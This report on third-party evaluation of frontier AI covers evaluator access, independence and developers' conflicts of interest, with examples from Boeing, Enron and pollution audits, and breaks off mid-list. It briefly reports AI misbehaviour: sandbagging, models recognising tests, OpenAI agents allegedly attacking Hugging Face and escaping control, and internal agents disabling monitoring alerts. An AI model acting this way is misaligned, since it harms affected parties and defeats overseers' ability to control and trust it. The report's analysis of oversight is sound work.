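# Third-party AI evaluators with deep access: independence, protection from retaliation and freedom from regulatory capture

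## Who evaluates frontier AI and what evaluators ask for

In third-party AI evaluation, outside organisations test advanced AI systems and examine the companies that build them. These companies, called frontier developers, are firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models, and third-party evaluators repeat, extend or check that work so that governments, customers and the public do not have to rely only on the developer's word. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

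In a typical model evaluation, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can hack into a computer system. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. Evaluators also assess the company itself by examining its safety procedures. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, groups the institute's tests by subject: misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking; effects on individuals and society, such as manipulation; the ability to act without human involvement; and the strength of safeguards. Developers use the results to decide what to do with a model. For example, a developer that learns its model is good at hacking may make it refuse certain requests from the general public, or postpone the release.

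### One evaluation, from contract to published summary

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, publishes the steps it follows, which are fairly typical of a pre-release evaluation.

An evaluation begins with an agreement on money, time, access and secrecy. SecureBio asks some for-profit clients to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It discloses which clients pay and refuses any funding that depends on the results. Secrecy clauses can be strict. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

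The developer then gives the evaluator a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. SecureBio asks for one as close as possible to what the public will get, and also for a version without safety filters or safety fine-tuning (the extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests). When a model refuses to answer, the evaluator learns only that the safeguard worked on that occasion, not what the model could do for a user who got round it. Developers sometimes agree to such requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside testers early checkpoints and models with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, where an evaluator may find signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).

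During testing, SecureBio compares the model's score on a holdout set, tasks it shows to nobody outside, with its score on the other tasks. A model that does much better on the more widely circulated tasks may have been trained on them. SecureBio also puts canary strings, distinctive pieces of text, into its tasks and checks whether any have leaked. It gives the developer only summary scores, because a task-by-task breakdown would let the developer tune the model to the test.

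Finally, the evaluator writes a report and shows it to the developer, which can identify confidential business information to be redacted. SecureBio does not let developers remove a result because it is unfavourable, and it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also withholds some material that might help an attacker. Where public disclosure is appropriate, its report comes out alongside the developer's system card, the document that accompanies a new model. System cards often mention outside tests but give little detail on how the testers reached their results.

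In practice, conditions are worse than this. According to a disclosure quoted by NPR, SecureBio agreed to five business days of testing before OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, narrowed its work to fit, and then got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this happens because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

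### Four kinds of evaluator

Many prominent evaluators are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) specialises in how models behave when they act on their own. It also runs a joint programme of pre-release evaluation with the research institute RAND, described on RAND's *Canary* page. Transluce investigates AI incidents and builds tools for studying what AI agents do. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. Apollo also offers a product, Watcher, so the nonprofit and commercial groups are not sharply separated.

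Commercial evaluators include Vals AI, Scale AI and Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Scale AI argued in *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* that outside testing firms spare governments the cost and delay of building their own testing infrastructure. Scale AI was promoting its own services, but the cost to governments is real.

Government institutes form a third group. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They do not need developers' fees, but they answer to governments, which have their own interests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that the centre would continue to advocate "for U.S. interests" in international discussions, as well as for good measurement science. The Trump administration temporarily blocked American developers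 from giving the British institute models for early testing. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reported that the administration lifted the block in autumn 2026.

Some evaluators are unaffiliated researchers: academics, security specialists and members of civil society groups who probe models without a contract. They usually have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They choose their own questions and have no obligations to the developer. But Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes researchers who work without legal protection or a shared channel for reporting flaws. As a result, many never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several others have the same problem.

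### From courtesy to public promise

Early outside testing took place at developers' discretion. METR examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally committed to letting the results influence release. METR's staff later asked people to stop saying that they had "audited" either model. They wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that these were informal pilots or research collaborations and did not amount to meaningful oversight.

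Developers then publicly agreed, at an international AI safety summit, to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". In the discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a SecureBio staff member found the phrase disappointing because it left his field to arrange access with each company separately. Miles Brundage, who leads an institute that promotes the auditing of AI companies, also complained to The Decoder that no one forces developers to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules".

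In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory testing. On 12 September he pledged that Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators, which are third-party evaluators whose staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems and people. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge, on the same day according to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

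Both men tied the pledge to the speed of development. Amodei's essay was titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first step in that programme and the promised access as "employee-like", covering training, evaluation and deployment. Companies that promise to move carefully are rivals with little reason to take each other's word for it, so an outsider has to check. The two companies also faced more immediate pressure from a run of incidents in which their systems had acted in ways they did not expect, and they expanded their outside testing afterwards.

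On paper, this was a large change. Testing a finished model for a few days shows how it behaves in those tests. An evaluator inside the company could also see how the developer trained the model, what it did when staff used it internally, and whether anyone acted on the warnings. But the pledges were still only promises, and the companies that made them would choose the evaluators and write the contracts. Anthropic soon named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading developers signed on 29 September, also included independent evaluation.

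### The evaluators' letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, released an open letter on 18 September, six days after the pledges. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want every frontier developer to embed evaluators whose work covers the company's models, any significant incident of real-world harm, and the company's practices in training, deployment, oversight, operations and safeguards.

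AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) opens with these conditions:

1. Developers should rely on evaluators that are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate possible conflicts of interest. At a minimum, no frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.
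2. Developers should bring in differing viewpoints and expertise. They should embed several organisations across the main areas of risk, each with deep technical knowledge of its area, and should let them tell the public where evaluators disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be transparent about their methods and findings, the access they had, and the broader terms of the evaluation. Developers should actively help them to be so.

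The signatories also ask for broad access to the companies and for protection from retaliation, as Reuters reported.

The first condition includes editorial control, the power to decide what a published report says or leaves out, as part of independence. An evaluator whose reports need the developer's approval is in no position to contradict the developer in public, even if the two have no financial tie. The ban on other commercial business most affects consulting firms, which may have several contracts with the same client. The second condition is more unusual. Most proposals for outside checking are based on one examiner and one verdict, whereas the signatories expect competent people to disagree and want the disagreement on record. That seems right for a science this young, and a developer would also find it harder to shop for a friendly evaluator if several others were evaluating it too.

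### An older standard, and the developers' view

The letter built on the Forum's existing standard for evaluations, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which dates from 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists Transluce, METR, RAND and SecureBio among the Forum's founding members and records that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions.

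The AEF-1 standard applies to a single evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its requirements. The evaluator needs technical access, which means at least being able to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally being able to see its internals. It also needs enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests. Finally, it needs analytic autonomy, which means control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The standard comes with a checklist on which evaluators disclose the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest.

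Outsiders know that SecureBio had four days with Astra only because of the checklist. The standard advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times as long. This disclosure is a real improvement on the years of non-disclosure agreements, but it did not get SecureBio more time. A voluntary standard among evaluators can expose bad terms, but an evaluator that wants the work may still have to accept them.

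Critics also find the standard weak on independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) counts twelve members in the Forum and objects that they are closely entangled with the AI industry and its donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he notes that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly forbid such a competitor to control the evaluator. The letter is stricter, since its signatories rule out ownership or governance by any frontier developer. Bak-Coleman also argues that an evaluator may soften a report for fear of losing future access, and that disclosure cannot remove this fear. That objection is harder to answer, but the demand for protection from retaliation is at least aimed at this problem.

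Developers had set out their own view a year before the pledges, in the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers. The report describes how member firms use outside evaluation "where appropriate" and gives outsiders three functions: to confirm the developer's own evaluations or safety claims, to add methods independent of the developer's, and to supply expertise that the developer lacks. It describes confirmation as examining how the developer ran its own tests and whether the conclusions follow.

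Confirmation is useful because someone who can see how a test was set up may catch an error that querying from outside could not reveal. But it takes the developer's framework as given, so a danger the developer never thought to test for may go unexamined. Throughout the report, the developer decides whether to engage outsiders, which it "may" do at the times and depths it expects to be most informative. Under AEF-1, by contrast, the evaluator judges whether the conditions were good enough and tells the public if they were not. Under the letter, the developer should accept evaluators whether or not it thinks the occasion is appropriate.

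By the autumn of 2026, the stated positions of companies and evaluators had moved closer. OpenAI said in September that both sides should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and that evaluators should control their findings while companies protect sensitive information. Nearly all of this is in line with AEF-1, but the questions of what counts as sensitive and who decides remained open.

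### Conditions for credible findings

Taken together, the evaluators' demands and the complaints of their critics yield five conditions:

- independence, meaning that the evaluator has no stake in the result, whether through payment, appointment or personal ties;
- deep access, meaning access beyond black-box queries to non-public material such as model internals, training records, logs of internal use, documents and staff;
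- control over findings, including a limit on what the developer may redact;
- protection from retaliation, for instance through a safe harbour, a promise or law that shields good-faith evaluators from legal action and account bans;
- freedom from regulatory capture, the steering of an oversight body towards the interests of those it oversees and away from the public's.

Evaluators need freedom from political pressure as well as from regulatory capture, because an evaluator that is independent of every company can still yield to a government that controls its budget or access.

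An evaluator can be independent, with no stake in the result, without being competent enough to find the truth, and vice versa. Adan and colleagues similarly distinguish an evaluator's autonomy from its capability to run and repeat tests and from its capacity to keep operating over time. They give the example of Kenya's AI Safety Institute, whose researchers designed new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili in a joint international exercise in 2025. The documents don't record Kenya running the models, and it is unknown whether the institute could have repeated the evaluation on its own.

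Competence in AI evaluation is scarce everywhere, as evaluators themselves acknowledge. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results meaningful outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that the field does not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that accuracy falls as the systems grow more complex. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Even a financially independent evaluator can miss these problems. Mallen does not consider the effort futile, though, and thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for some very long-term goal.

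Expertise and independence are also hard to combine. Robin Bloomfield, who came to AI evaluation from nuclear safety, pointed out that people with the necessary expertise will probably have encountered the people they examine. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for or with a developer may leave few people who understand the systems. The developer's own staff are the extreme case, since they know the model better than any outsider and have the most to lose from a bad result.

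## Self-assessment of catastrophic risk as a conflict of interest

Before a frontier developer releases a model, its staff judge how dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards suffice. This self-assessment includes catastrophic risk. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), that term means the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats. The people making the judgement work for the company that wants to sell the model, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a "structural conflict of interest". The argument has four premises:

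1. The developer gains from releasing the model.
2. If the model caused a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on other people.
3. The developer chooses the tests, the threshold at which a result counts as dangerous, and what to publish.
4. Outsiders cannot check the result.

Therefore the developer's verdict deserves less trust than that of an equally competent evaluator with nothing at stake.

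The gains from releasing a model include revenue, investment and a better position against rivals. A developer also gains from using a powerful model internally before anyone outside can buy it, so the same conflict arises over decisions to continue training or testing. But the harm from a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, would mostly fall on people with no connection to the company, who had never bought the product or agreed to the risk.

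Black-box access to the public version of a model does little to close this gap. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to keep some safety information secret. They conclude that publishing more information is not enough, and that someone independent has to see the confidential material.

A developer with every incentive to call its model safe may be right that it is safe, but it might have given the same verdict about a dangerous model.

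### A worked example

Suppose releasing a model would earn a firm $10 billion and bring everyone else benefits worth $20 billion. Suppose also that release carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that does $50 trillion in harm, and that the firm is worth $1 trillion. These numbers are invented.

| | The firm | Society, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $10 billion | $30 billion |
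| Loss in a catastrophe | $1 trillion at most | $50 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 0.1% chance | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected net result | gain of $9 billion | loss of $20 billion |
| Release pays if the chance is below | 1% | 0.06% |

The expected harm is 0.1% of $50 trillion, or $50 billion. The firm can't lose more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. The firm therefore expects to profit from a release that has an expected net cost to society of $20 billion.

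The firm would still profit from release at any chance of catastrophe up to 1%, while society would break even at 0.06%. Between those two figures, a firm that cared only about money would want to release a model that society would want it to hold back. Below 0.06%, release would benefit both.

This leaves out that the firm's managers and their families would face the same catastrophe as everyone else, and that some managers seem to fear it sincerely. Dollars are also a crude measure of mass death. But even a manager who fully values his own family's lives has no selfish reason to value everyone else's.

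### Concealment and motivated judgement

A conflict of interest can corrupt an assessment in two ways. Staff may hide a result they know is bad. Or, when nobody knows the right answer, the people deciding may settle on the convenient one, perhaps without noticing.

In the example, suppose the evidence is consistent with any chance of catastrophe between 0.03% and 0.3%. The expected harm is $15 billion at the low end, where release looks good for everyone, and $150 billion at the high end, where it looks terrible. A firm can therefore make release look good by picking the low end, without lying to anyone.

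Motivated judgement is probably a more common problem in AI than concealment, because the science is so unsettled. It is also harder to deter, because fines for false statements and protection for whistleblowers may discourage concealment but do little about someone who believes what he is saying. The judgement therefore has to come from someone who doesn't benefit from the answer.

Brundage and colleagues write that pressure to meet a release date may force a company's safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves.

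Anthropic publishes more than most developers about how it assesses its models, and its documents show where it has discretion, starting with whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Until February 2026 its policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but conceded that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so that it did not have to rely solely on those assessments.

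Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In April it clarified that this meant doubling progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Each change may well reflect something the company had learned, but someone who sees only the new wording cannot tell whether a model that would have failed under the old threshold now passes.

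Developers also have discretion over how much effort they put into testing, and a half-hearted test can make a capable model look weak. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it responded by extending the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. That reason is sensible, but Anthropic was judging the 

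importance of its own lapses and extending its own deadline.

A company that assesses its own models also chooses how to word the results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model had done so. That wording makes uncertainty a reason for caution, whereas describing the same test results as "no clear evidence that the model crosses the threshold" would make it a reason to go ahead. Even a company that adopts the cautious wording has to decide how much doubt is enough to use it.

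Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's experts draft a Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of its models' dangers, and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation is a precedent for letting a manufacturer's employees certify its products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers, but it has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers. At Boeing, authorised employees did this work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

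Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot command. False readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and had described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the simulator result but did not tell the agency.

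Boeing also had a financial reason to conclude that pilots did not need simulator training for the new model, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they did. In an internal 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the certification staff who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A review panel of American and foreign aviation authorities also found signs of such pressure.

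Both concealment and motivated judgement seem to have played a part. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged. The four-second assumption looks more like motivated judgement, because FAA guidance permitted it and it supported the conclusion Boeing wanted.

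AI developers face fairly similar incentives. In both industries, employees judge the safety of a product whose delay would cost their employer money, and they know things that outsiders don't. AI leaves more room for motivated judgement, because developers have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate a probability, whereas aircraft engineers have decades of data on how components fail. If delegation could fail even when the FAA had the legal power to keep the 737 MAX on the ground, a voluntary self-assessment deserves less confidence still.

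The Boeing case shows that a conflict of interest can help cause a disaster, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. People cite Boeing because two aircraft crashed, but American airlines had an excellent safety record for many years under the same system of delegation. The crashes also had other causes, including poor communication within the FAA and the conditions each crew faced.

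### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

A developer that judges its own models can also change the rules it judges them by. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

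Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

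This argument has some merit. In the worked example, suppose a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, so that the firm's own release raises the chance of catastrophe by only 0.02 percentage points. The expected harm it adds is $10 billion. If the benefits stayed at $30 billion, society would gain $20 billion from the release instead of losing $20 billion. The benefits would shrink as well, since some customers would have used the rival's model. Whether society gains now depends on how much danger the rival would create anyway, and the firm again makes that estimate.

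Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic itself gave this as a justification for changing the policy. Anthropic thereby conceded that its own interests may bias its self-assessment. The change makes it easier for a company to be candid, because it loses less by declaring a threshold crossed, but the declaration then does less to protect anyone.

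Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They point out that the pause commitment was never unconditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors failed to match them. They would rather have a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't follow. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains why it decided to proceed and covers some models it uses only internally. The blogger Zvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counting among Anthropic's abandoned promises a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

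Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If it justifies going ahead partly by the danger that competitors already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, must approve the Risk Report. But Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to commission a full outside review only when a report covered highly capable models and was heavily redacted, and the company's own leaders and trustees judged whether a report met those conditions. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". In April, Anthropic let the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers, which loosens the executives' control somewhat.

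Outsiders who had relied on Anthropic's promise of a pause had no way to enforce it once the company concluded that keeping it would do more harm than good. None of this shows that Anthropic misjudged the risk of any particular model.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests models. The suit followed a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

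The state also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California claims this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

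These are allegations, and a plaintiff picks the facts that help its case. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July that included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. He told both outlets that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would keep doing so. When IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* appeared, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

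The figure of 80 is the most telling allegation because the state attributes it to OpenAI. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a definition of losing control, the figure could include trivial events or leave out serious ones that nobody noticed. But if California's comparison with the public record is right, people outside OpenAI had been judging its safety from an incomplete list of incidents.

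The suit also shows that a developer's conflict of interest begins before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so the harm came from testing, and an evaluator who checked only finished products would have been too late to prevent it.

OpenAI had faced a related complaint in February, when a watchdog group alleged that it had broken its own safety commitments, and possibly California law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The company told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

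### Objections

Defenders of self-assessment can reply that insiders know the most. This reply is compatible with all four premises but weakens the inference from them to the conclusion, since a well-informed developer may be more reliable than an outsider with four days of black-box access.

The sensible response is to give outside evaluators better access while still using what insiders know. But that knowledge helps only if the company acts on it. NPR reports that, after the July attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. According to the California Attorney General, the company says it did not know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it days later.

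Another objection is that reputation and liability already restrain firms. A developer whose model causes a disaster will lose customers and face lawsuits, which weakens the premise that most of the harm falls on others. This objection is a good one for moderate harms. A trillion-dollar firm that expected the courts to make it pay for $5 billion in damage from its model would have a strong reason to prevent that damage.

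It fails for catastrophes, because the worked example already assumes perfect liability, with the firm losing everything it has, and release still pays. Actual penalties can be far smaller. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. In the suit against OpenAI, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

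Insurance could in principle make a firm pay for the risk in advance, but Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether. The prospect of large losses also failed to prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, though it may have prevented others. By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding of the aircraft to cost it more than $18 billion.

Developers have also published damaging findings about themselves. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Bonta noted in his suit. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Anthropic published its testing lapses in 2024. These examples weaken the premise about control over tests and publication, because developers do not always use that control to make themselves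 look good.

Such admissions deserve more trust than reassurances do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A disinterested evaluator flags 80 of the dangerous models and mistakenly flags 45 safe ones. A developer reluctant to raise the alarm flags only 40 of the dangerous models and 9 safe ones. When the developer calls a model dangerous, it is right 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the evaluator. But about 6% of the models the developer clears are dangerous, compared with about 2% for the evaluator.

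Publishing some bad news harms a company less than it seems, because a company that warns that its model is alarmingly good at hacking is also telling customers and investors how capable the model is. Readers also cannot tell from a company's published findings how many it has withheld. OpenAI had already started to disclose incidents voluntarily when California reported the figure of more than 80.

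## Independence in payment, appointment and personal ties

An outside evaluator improves on self-assessment only if it has no stake of its own in the result. Whether it has one depends on four questions:

1. Who chooses the evaluator?
2. Who pays it?
3. Who can end the engagement or refuse to renew it?
4. What could the evaluator's people gain from the developer later, through equity, jobs or other contracts?

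An evaluator can be independent in one of these ways but not in another. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to write an account of what had happened. METR says it took no payment for this, according to CNBC (2026), but OpenAI still chose it. If a regulator instead picks the evaluator, sets its fee and bills the developer, the payment gives the developer no influence because it can't switch to another evaluator. But if the evaluator's lead researcher hopes to work for the developer next year, the evaluator still has a reason to be lenient.

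A developer's power to end an engagement is easy to overlook because the developer may never need to use it. Brundage and colleagues point out that refusing payment that depends on the result doesn't remove this power, because an evaluator may still hope for future work. The fear of losing access, which Bak-Coleman raised, applies even to an evaluator funded by donations.

### Enron's auditor

In the auditee-pays model, a company chooses and pays its own examiner, as public companies generally do for their financial audits. An auditor that refuses to approve misleading accounts may lose the client at once, whereas one that approves them suffers only if the truth comes out, perhaps years later.

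Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts and overstated its profits until it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions, and Andersen collapsed in 2002.

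An evaluator should not get too much of its revenue from one client, but a cap on that share does little unless the evaluator also takes care over how it rewards the individuals who do the work. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically set the cap at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Andersen would have met that limit easily, since its worldwide revenue was about $9 billion a year and Enron accounted for well under 1% of it. Andersen could have afforded to lose Enron, but losing the account would probably have damaged the careers of the partners who ran it.

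After Enron, Congress set up the PCAOB to oversee company auditors and restricted the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

### Shopping for a credit rating

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the issuer is to repay, and the issuer usually picks and pays the agency. An issuer can find out what grade several agencies would give and then hire the most generous one, so a strict agency loses business even if nobody asks it to lie.

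Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities called collateralised debt obligations, many of which were rated AAA, the top grade. Of those that Standard & Poor's rated AAA between 2005 and 2007, 80% had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012). This doesn't prove that fees corrupted the ratings, because the agencies, like almost everyone else, also failed to foresee how far house prices would fall.

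Two studies that they cite are better evidence. Griffin and Tang found that, within one rating agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

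More competition can make the problem worse. In a theoretical model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, competition between rating agencies encourages issuers to shop around, and inflated ratings are especially likely when the issuer pays part of the fee after seeing the grade. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment. An agency paid upfront doesn't have to please the issuer to collect that fee, but the issuer can still choose another agency next time.

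### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that different arrangements make examiners more truthful comes from a randomised trial in the industrial state of Gujarat in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010 and published the final results in 2013 (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

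Since 1996, a court had required many heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant hired and paid. Auditors visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney emissions. The court had anticipated conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

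The system worked badly anyway. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Most of the plants were textile plants, where a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500). Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to the trial's funder, adds that many of the best-regarded auditors had cut back or closed their auditing business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

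The trial covered all 473 plants in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, that were subject to these private audits. The researchers drew lots to put 233 of them under new rules and leave 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
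3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat measurements backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

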